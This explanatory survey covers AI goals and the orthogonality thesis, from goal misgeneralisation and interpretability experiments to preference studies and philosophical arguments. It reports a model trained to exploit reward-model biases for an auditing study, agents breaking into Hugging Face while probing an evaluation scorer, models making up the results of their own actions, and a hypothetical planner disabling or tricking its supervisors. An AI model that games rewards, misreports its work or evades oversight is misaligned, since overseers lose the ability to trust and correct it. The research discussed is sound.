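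De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and to agents whose sensors and movements stay the same, and it would take too much computation for a large model. The search also stopped at several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. A better search could fix this last problem, but no search can show that the agent cared about the role a thing plays in its predictions. A paperclip and a perfect fake, for example, can play nearly the same role when only one of them matters to the agent's goal.

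### Goals that describe something still to be found

According to a recent argument, resolving some of this openness is a task for the agent. Suppose people in the early 1800s had built a superintelligence and given it their values, and it went on permitting slavery. Whether they had succeeded would depend on whether they wanted it to follow their opinions at the time or to serve something that those opinions were about. Now suppose someone tells an AI to maximise humanity's long-term productivity. The AI might at first judge forced labour efficient, then reject it after learning that people produce more when they run their own lives. Its goal would be the same, but it would know more about what the goal requires.

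The argument works if the words of the goal refer to a property that investigation can reveal, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry. The AI's intelligence would then help it understand its own goal better. This doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because somebody still had to give the AI that goal and not another. It also doesn't show that the AI would reach humane conclusions. If "productivity" meant only output per hour, and forced labour did raise output, an AI that investigated honestly would favour forced labour.

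Investigation can also end with more than one answer. For centuries people used "jade" for what turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who had wanted jade all her life could learn the options from chemistry and still not know whether she wanted both. She might find on reflection that she had only ever cared about the colour, but she might also find nothing in her earlier wishes that decides it.

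An agent that is unsure what it would value on reflection has a reason to reflect before it acts. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend Jeffrey's theory to agents that refine their values, and prove a counterpart of a well-known theorem about the value of information. Suppose, for example, that an agent values all paperclips at 1 each, but suspects that on reflection it will value steel ones at 2 and plastic ones at 0, or the other way round, with equal chances. If it chooses which kind to make now, it can expect a value of 1 per paperclip. If it reflects first, it can expect 2. This doesn't show that its earlier goal already determined which kind it should value.

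### No fact, several facts or too little evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even a complete record of an agent's behaviour is insufficient evidence of its goal. To conclude that there is no fact about the goal, we would also have to assume that only behaviour could make a goal attribution true. Goal realists deny this, and interpretationists also require that an interpretation make sense of the agent. Jeffrey and Bolker's result has the same limit. Someone who knows only what an agent prefers cannot fully separate its beliefs from its desires, but an engineer who can examine the agent's predictions separately knows more than its preferences.

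Some of the remaining gaps are in the agents themselves. If the same connections in a network produce both its preferences and its mistakes, a complete wiring diagram won't separate them, and two descriptions of its goals may be equally good. The woman who wanted jade may be in a similar position. In these cases it is reasonable to say that several answers are equally good, although many others are plainly wrong, such as that the woman wanted granite.

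There may be no fact about what an agent's goal implies in cases it has never had to cover, such as quantities the agent can't represent or squares that its model left out. People's goals are often vague in this way and are still real, just as a mountain is real although nobody can say exactly where it ends. For a machine that makes stationery in an ordinary factory, the unclear cases may never arise. A machine that searches for the largest possible number of paperclips is more likely to run into them, because the easiest thing to make that might count as a paperclip is usually one that nobody had in mind.

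## What tests on trained AI systems have found

A trained network is a long list of numbers, none of which is labelled as the goal. Researchers can test what a network is pursuing by putting it in a situation where rival goals would lead to different actions, or by changing something inside it and observing what it does. They first tried both methods on small networks that play simple games.

### The coin at the end of the level

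*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that researchers still cite as the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, only the coin earned a reward, and it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

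Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent stays capable in new surroundings but seems to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The reward could not determine which goal the agent learned, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were.

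The number of coins an agent collects can be a misleading sign of whether it wants them, because an agent that only runs right will hit some by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the standard agent had a moderate desire for coins. It may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

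"Go to the end of the level" is ambiguous, since the agent might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "keep moving right" is the better description. Their training method also produces a component called the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. An engineer who took the critic for the agent's evaluator would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. But the critic only helps to train the part that chooses actions, so McDermott's warning about names applies to it too.

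Another of their games tested whether an agent can come to pursue a means for its own sake. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had. If its final goal had been to open chests and it had understood the game, it would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

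These results fit interpretationism well. Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to define goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a policy that kept going to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of being an agent. It gave about 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation can therefore distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from a system that has only stopped working, but it soon takes too much computation in larger environments.

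The experiment gives less support to goal realists. Langosco and colleagues say it does not show that the agent carries out an inner search for some objective. An agent could run right out of a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles, much as Alexander's robot shoots at whatever looks blue.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigates what produces this kind of behaviour by examining the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. This is also an older result, and the network is tiny by current standards. In training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

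Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Using only three distances, they could predict its choice 82.4% of the time, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps between them. A planner that wanted to save effort would care about the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. This network seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals, each of which takes over in certain contexts, though Belrose and Pope would probably call these heuristics.

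About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers were where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, the researchers ran it on one maze while replacing the numbers in those channels with numbers from a second maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, although they also seem to carry something else.

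Mini and colleagues then raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage, corresponding to a spot where there was no cheese. The network often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese. Nobody had worked out a route there for the network, so the edit appears to pass the evaluator-replacement test.

But the edit may have changed the network's representation of where the cheese is rather than its goal, as with the mixed-up columns in the paperclip agent's world model. A clearer test would make the network avoid the cheese, or seek something else, while it still tracked the cheese correctly. It may not be possible to separate the goal from the representation here, because if the network uses the cheese's position only to go there, the same numbers may both describe the maze and set the destination.

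Editing the channels also gave only partial control over where the network went. For each square of a small maze, the researchers measured how likely the network was to take each step of the direct path to that square. The average probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. If the network has the goal of reaching the cheese, that goal is not stored in a single place.

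### Changing a plan without changing the aim

The maze network may not plan at all. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents much better evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think ahead. The network's designers had not given it a world model or a search procedure.

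Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would store both the direction from which it would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They looked for this information with probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from some of a network's internal numbers. Each probe took the 32 numbers for one square and gave one of five answers (up, down, left, right or never). These probes predicted the network's later moves far better than probes given only the board.

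When the researchers drew the answers as arrows, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps before moving, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan. In some puzzles the arrows first showed a short route that wouldn't work, then changed to a longer one that would.

A network can contain information without using it, so the researchers also altered the plans. They built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added numbers that meant "never" to the squares on the short route, and numbers that meant "this way" at the start of the long one. They did this in 200 puzzles where the player had two routes and 200 where a box did, and compared the results with those of edits of about the same size from untrained probes.

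| Layer of the network | Player takes the long route | Same, with a random edit | Box takes the long route | Same, with a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for random edits varied widely between probes, but the real edits did better in every layer. An edit counted as a success only if the network still solved the puzzle, so a successful edit changed the network's route but not its aim of getting the boxes onto the targets. In terms of the paperclip agent, Bush and colleagues interfered with the search and left the evaluator unchanged.

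This counts against the idea that training only ever produces reflexes. The network seems to search through plans, as Hubinger and colleagues' optimisers do, but Bush and colleagues did not isolate an explicit objective. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from examples in which it dropped a bad plan for a better one. Nobody has yet found a part of this network that they could change to make it push boxes into corners just as skilfully. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

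### The next step of a language model

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) applies similar methods to language models working through coding tasks with several steps. It finds that the output of certain attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, encodes the step the model will take next. This encoding can make a model carry out the same step in a different programming language, which requires different symbols. The encoding therefore seems to represent what the step should achieve and not just the next few words.

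The researchers also built a probe that describes the coming step in ordinary language. It gave informative answers outside coding, including about the intentions of a model with harmful aims. If this result holds up, it will be useful to goal realists, because an engineer could compare a model's next step with the model's own description of what it is doing. But a step in a coding task is an instrumental goal, and the user supplied the task, so finding such a step inside a model doesn't show that the model has a final goal of its own.

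*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal activations. A language model had to find its way to a goal square in a grid. It did worse on harder grids, but changing a grid without making it harder had little effect. Inside the model, the researchers found a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. After the model had reasoned about its move in words, its activations held less information about the map and more about the next action, so someone who looked for the goal only at that point might miss it. The researchers also warn that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

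### An objective that auditors had to find

Researchers can check a method of finding goals more directly if they already know the goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an unusual objective and asked other researchers to discover it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores replies. Marks and colleagues taught their model about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to replies with some irrelevant feature. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes.

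The model went on to exploit other reward-model biases that it had only read about. This is the best evidence that it had learned an objective and not just a set of separate habits. The description "it does whatever it believes reward models score highly" predicted behaviour that nobody had trained, just as "it wants paperclips" predicted the search for a second-hand machine.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The experiment suggests that people can be right or wrong about a trained model's objective, and that conversation alone may not be enough to find it. It doesn't show that auditors could find an objective that arose by accident. The training data in this experiment contained documents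 about the mistakes the model exploited, which a team could find by searching. There might be no such documents for an accidental objective, and auditors would have no known answer to check their conclusion against.

Investigators of real incidents are in that harder position. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave its judgement on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer in their evaluation worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

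### How hard a model tries

It is easier to give a model a goal and see how fully it pursues it. Someone who fails to build a tall tower may be bad at building or may not be trying, and a test that counts only the height can't tell these apart. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has the same limit, since a less competent system will usually score lower. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all its abilities:

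GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing at random would give an average of 15 cm. The model would average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can, but in practice it averages 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that could average at most 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers, because it had used its full ability.

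Everitt and colleagues tested models on each part of the task separately to find out what they can do. In one test, a model only had to estimate the height of a block. Each measurement had a typical error of about 10%, and the model was told that there was no limit on the number of measurements. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Two of its readings differed by only 0.12 cm, far less than the likely error, and a third was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

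In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues scored eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on how fully they used their abilities. Most did not use them fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers recorded whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model. The scores are a poor guide to what current systems would do, because all eight models are now old and the researchers could not test models that reason at length before answering, as these often made up the results of their own actions.

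A low score also doesn't mean that a model has no goal, because Everitt and colleagues measure only how far it pursues the goal in its instructions. Its developers may have trained it to be brief and finish quickly, which would give it a reason to stop measuring. Someone who looked only at the towers would call the model half-hearted, but it might be pursuing a different mixture of goals very well.

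### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim about the goals of language models. They listed 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked more than 20 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question several times and swapped the order of the options.

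From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome. A model's answers vary, so they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If less poverty has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0 and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose less poverty about 84% of the time.

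Larger models fitted this formula better and had fewer circular preferences of the kind that led the agent with the stapler to lose its wire. If a model chose by tossing coins, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models grow.

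The representation theorems show that a modeller can describe a system with a utility function if its choices are coherent, but not that the system uses one. A model that has read millions of opinions about poverty and kayaks could rank outcomes involving them consistently without trying to bring any of those outcomes about. Mazeika and colleagues therefore looked inside the models and found that probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal numbers, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the models contain the information. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether altering it changed the models' choices, a kind of test that Bush and colleagues did run on plans.

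They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. In another experiment, they retrained a smaller model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model named its highest-ranked option in 36.6% of open questions before the retraining and its new highest-ranked option in 30.0% afterwards, so its open answers followed the change to some extent. But the retraining could have altered the whole network, so we can't conclude that one set of utilities was responsible for both kinds of answer. The open questions also tested only what the model said, not what it would do.

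### The option to have no preference

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that the OpenAI model would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They noted that the model might deny valuing people differently if asked directly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the form of the question had made GPT-4o seem to value some countries' people more than others. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-answer scale with no neutral option, and it again seemed to value some countries' people more. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

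Other changes of form also had large effects. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating two cover letters changed which cultural values it seemed to favour.

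Mazeika and colleagues had also checked whether the wording mattered. GPT-4o gave similar preferences in seven languages, with typing errors, and with options labelled "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". But in all these tests the model had to choose one of the two outcomes. The two sets of results are compatible, because GPT-4o's choices are stable when it has to choose, but it declines to choose when it can.

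The disagreement is over what a stable forced choice means. A diner who says she likes two soups equally, but always orders the tomato, may simply have a habit for settling ties. If we raised the price of the tomato soup, she would switch if it were only a habit, but might pay more if she preferred it. The ratio of ten lives to one suggests that GPT-4o was doing more than settling ties. But Mazeika and colleagues calculated that ratio from curves fitted to forced choices, whereas Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, so they did not test it. Khan and colleagues also offered the neutral answer for only this one result, so we don't know how much of the wider ranking of 500 outcomes would hold if models could decline to choose.

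For an interpretationist, the best account of GPT-4o has to cover both kinds of answer. That account might be that the model treats lives as equal when it can and otherwise relies on associations from its training data. A supporter of the as-if view would say that each questionnaire has its own utility function, and that neither function belongs to the model.

### From preferences to actions

Later work has made the larger claim harder to defend. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that researchers currently disagree about whether coherence rises or falls with capability. Its evidence against Mazeika and colleagues includes 2026 findings that fitted preferences fail to hold when researchers make controlled edits to the options, and that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. It also cites Zhou and Ackerman, who found that a model's stated preferences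 do not predict its behaviour on real tasks.

That last finding matters most for whether these preferences are goals, because an agent that wants something should put in more effort when success would bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the utilities that researchers measure in language models and what the models do. It also describes earlier work in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

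A model that prefers an outcome may still perform no better when promised it, either because it is already doing its best or because it does not believe that anyone will deliver the outcome. Everitt and colleagues' results make the first explanation less likely as a general rule, since their models were not using their full abilities and did somewhat better with encouragement. The second is harder to rule out in a text-only test. A more convincing test would let a model bring about the outcome itself by sacrificing some performance on its assigned task, and check whether it does so for the outcomes it ranks highest.

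## What each view implies for the independence of intelligence and goals

An experiment on one language model can only provide evidence about that model's goals. The orthogonality thesis is about every agent that anyone could build, so one highly intelligent and kind machine would not refute it. People therefore argue about the thesis mostly by describing imaginary agents, and what those descriptions prove depends on what it takes to have a goal.

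The weak form of the thesis claims that an agent could have any tractable goal, and the strong form claims that pursuing such a goal would involve no extra difficulty.

| View | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realism | True if some possible mechanism combines great skill with the goal | True of designs with a separate evaluator, open for other designs |
| Interpretationism | True if an interpreter requires only coherence | Depends on how much sense a goal has to make |
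| As-if view | Trivially true unless the modeller limits what counts | Has little content without the same limits |
| Binding goals | May hold for skill at planning and fail for full rationality | Also fails for full rationality |

### A paperclip maximiser made of parts

A goal realist needs only one suitable mechanism to show that a clever paperclip maximiser is possible. The agent with the roll of wire is a small example. A better world model and a faster search would make it more intelligent without changing the evaluator that counts paperclips.

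Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, accepts that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of machines whose programmer writes in a utility function and could just as easily write in another. He calls this kind of utility function prescriptive. A descriptive utility function only summarises preferences that the agent has for other reasons. Neural networks, evolved programs and humans aren't built around a prescriptive function, so Armstrong looks for arguments that cover them too.

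One of his arguments starts with an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of any decision. Suppose someone connects it to a machine of human-level intelligence whose goal is to maximise paperclips. That machine can ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one with the most paperclips. Together they make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle.

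Armstrong also imagines a program that measures progress towards some goal and deletes the rest of the AI if progress is too slow. The rest of the AI wants only to survive, so it works hard at whatever the program measures. An engineer could redirect the whole system by changing what the program measures. This is a reason to say that the whole system has the goal, even though the planning part wants something else. But a very clever planner would have a reason to disable the program. Armstrong concedes that a similar design, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee.

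Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that are too complex for the agent and goals about its own intelligence. Unlike Yudkowsky, he allows logically impossible goals. For example, an agent could try to disprove, within classical logic, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". It would soon realise it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Goal realists can accept such goals, because an evaluator can score a result that never happens.

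### How much sense a goal has to make

Armstrong's own test for a goal is closer to interpretationism. He assumes in a footnote that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is one of its goals.

An interpreter who requires only coherence can accept the weak thesis on this basis, while one who also requires a goal to be intelligible will accept a narrower range of goals. Armstrong points out that humans include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and that an AI could have any goal a human has ever had, since it could be a digital copy of the person who had it. He then imagines a charity worker who is obsessed with saving the lives of people she never meets, and replaces "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe".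 The stricter interpreter would object to that step, but the altered charity worker would still be very good at filling the universe with paperclips.

Interpretationism also limits the goals of unintelligent agents, whichever kind of charity the interpreter uses. A machine that is bad at everything gives an interpreter very little to interpret. If it is so bad at avoiding paperclips that it always makes as many as it can, the best interpretation is that it wants them. Armstrong considers only highly intelligent agents, on the grounds that any agent can be made stupider. An interpretationist could reply that an agent made stupid enough would no longer have the same goal.

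### When the thesis is too easy to prove

The as-if view makes the thesis almost too easy to prove. In a draft of his paper *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong treats every goal as a utility function to be maximised, and remarks that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions "can always be seen as maximising a certain utility function". The twitching robot counted as a perfect maximiser under the same construction.

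This remark doesn't prove the thesis by itself, because it provides a utility function for every agent, whereas the thesis requires an intelligent agent for every goal. But a modeller can easily provide the agent as well. For any utility function and any finite series of choices, at least one policy scores highest, and a system could follow that policy by looking up each move in a table. If the system receives one yes-or-no observation before each of 40 decisions, the table needs about two trillion entries. A table for running a factory would be far too big to build, but it exists as a mathematical object. If the weak thesis requires only that kind of existence, it is true of every goal.

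The word "intelligence" has a similar problem. Suppose an agent is intelligent to the extent that it maximises its utility function, and the modeller can choose any function. Everything, including the twitching robot, is then maximally intelligent, so intelligence can't vary independently of goals. For the thesis to have any content on the as-if view, the modeller has to choose the goal in advance and ask how well a machine of feasible size could achieve it.

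In the published paper, Armstrong leaves out the remark and starts from goals that someone can measure, so that an agent could earn a reward for achieving them. He then considers AIXI, a mathematical specification of an agent that would earn rewards about as well as any agent could. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would have to compute things that no computer can. But we can imagine a similar agent designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the designer could succeed, the machine is possible even though the designer isn't. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that such a machine is possible must believe that even a highly motivated society with a million years to work on it could never design an efficient machine with that goal. This makes the denial sound implausible, but it doesn't prove that the imaginary designer would succeed for every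 goal.

Armstrong admits that people who reject moral realism may find his thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defends it because others deny it. Kornai, for example, starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complains that people defend a version of the orthogonality thesis that is true but useless, then apply one that is useful but implausible. Supporters had told him that arbitrarily powerful agents couldn't have circular preferences, because these don't count as goals. But an intelligent agent might also rule out other goals, for reasons nobody has discovered yet. If "any goal" means any goal that our current understanding doesn't exclude, Geraschenko thinks the thesis is probably false. If it means any goal that a powerful agent can have,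 the thesis is a tautology. He compares the argument from the huge number of possible minds to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers.

Yudkowsky replied that his case only begins with the number of possible minds, which makes "at least one AI has this property" more likely to be true than "all AIs have this property". He said his later arguments, such as the one that an agent would try to keep its goal, don't support circular preferences. He added that excluding circular preferences wouldn't affect any use people make of the thesis, since friendly AIs and paperclip maximisers would both still be possible. Geraschenko answered that these arguments still don't show that the thesis is true of the agents we ought to care about.

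His complaint is a good one against anyone who concludes that we will probably build such a machine just because it is possible. But the thesis can be useful without predicting what we will build. We can name a goal in advance, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and ask whether great intelligence would prevent an agent from having it. If it wouldn't, engineers can't rely on a machine's intelligence to make it safe. Armstrong thinks this warning is the main use of the thesis for people who design AI.

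### Whether a planner would question its own goal

If some goals are binding, the thesis may still be true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. It would be false of full rationality, because a fully rational agent would also respond to its reasons for adopting the binding goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn of human extinction confuse these two kinds of intelligence. They set out the usual argument as follows:

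- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- Superintelligent AI therefore poses a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. An AI would need general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, to escape human control, but the claim about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence.

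Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, because it has no information about anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider its electricity supply, its opponent's psychology and whether someone might turn it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think about all this would never wonder whether winning at chess is important. They see no principled reason why a superintelligent Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

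Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A program can take a very wide view for the sake of a narrow goal, just as Müller and Cannon's own general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war. The Go program could consider any thought that a human can without necessarily concluding that it is true. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe a falsehood, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same, and a very intelligent Go program would see that.

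This reply depends on judging "better" by the program's own goal, and moral realists dispute that reading. Häggström accepts that he would be wrong if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would make it act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligence couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its final goal had never simply been to make paperclips. He now concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind.

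Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers on two parts of this combination. Among specialists in metaethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Even internalism wouldn't ensure that a machine behaves morally, because an internalist can say that a machine which calls killing wrong and then kills everyone was never making genuine moral judgements.

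The philosopher Peter Railton has a more practical reason to expect intelligence and good behaviour to go together. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that removing one ability would damage the other. This would make an amoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible. Dung answers that a machine whose moral reasoning improved with its other reasoning might still not care about the conclusions. To refute the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent, critics would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities.

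Dung finds some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards. Researchers can train a system to score highly on almost any reward function, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles. This shows that considerable skill can serve a pointless aim, but it is weaker evidence that people can choose the aim, since the agents rewarded for reaching a coin learned to keep moving right instead. Dung also says it is an open question whether just any reward function could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

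Müller and Cannon accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, so they mainly object to calling such a machine superintelligent. They doubt that a machine could plan widely without ever questioning its goal, but Häggström's reply shows that wide-ranging thought doesn't by itself require a machine to question its goal.

### Goals that change as an agent learns

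The AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks intelligence affects goals without leading every agent to the same one. She calls something orthogonal if it is basically independent of intelligence, diagonal if it converges on a single point as intelligence increases, and oblique if greater intelligence changes it but doesn't make it the same in every agent. According to her obliqueness thesis, agents have oblique parts and don't tend to divide into an orthogonal part that contains their values and a diagonal part that contains their beliefs.

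Taylor's main target is the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which she interprets as a claim about the length of programs. If K is the length of the shortest program for something, the strong form implies roughly that

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + a constant

She objects that some goals can reuse parts of the agent's mind. An agent's evaluator can refer to paperclips in a few symbols if the agent's world model already includes them, but it needs a long definition if the model includes only particles. Some combinations of intelligence and goal are therefore more natural than others. This is a good reason not to treat all goals as equally likely. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's version of the strong form, because he denies only that there is any extra difficulty, and reusing parts makes some agents simpler than the formula predicts.

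Taylor's argument about changing world models is more damaging. De Blanc's method for translating a goal from an old model into a new one required choices that the goal didn't settle, and Taylor doubts that a satisfactory method exists. Translation would be easy if new theories only added detail to old ones, but in physics they have sometimes contradicted them. We could look for the translation that distorts the old goal least, but she thinks choosing how to measure distortion is more like a preference than a requirement of rationality. She suggests that the concept of a paperclip is most useful at around human-level intelligence and becomes less natural beyond it.

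Taylor also argues that we can't always separate an agent's beliefs from its values. A change in one can offset a change in the other and leave the agent's choices the same, as with Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem. Her own example works even when the agent's actions don't affect what the world is like. Take the choice between 1,000 paperclips from factory A and an even chance of 3,000 from factory B. Suppose a second agent gives twice as much weight to the possibility that the new machine works, which raises its probability to 2/3, but values paperclips half as much if the machine works. Factory A then scores 2/3 × 500 + 1/3 × 1,000, or about 667, and factory B scores 2/3 × 1,500 = 1,000. Factory B is still worth one and a half times as much as factory A, so the two agents make the same choice.

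A goal realist can answer that an engineer could tell these agents apart by looking inside them. Taylor accepts that this is one of her weaker arguments. She relies more on logical induction to support the claim that reasoning can change beliefs and values together. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Many programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so different versions of the method may end up with different probabilities for them. These probabilities resemble values in that respect. But the method keeps adjusting them to fit its other conclusions, and it is hard to know in advance which statements these are. If agents estimated the worth of outcomes in this way, reflection would change their values without leading them all to the same ones.

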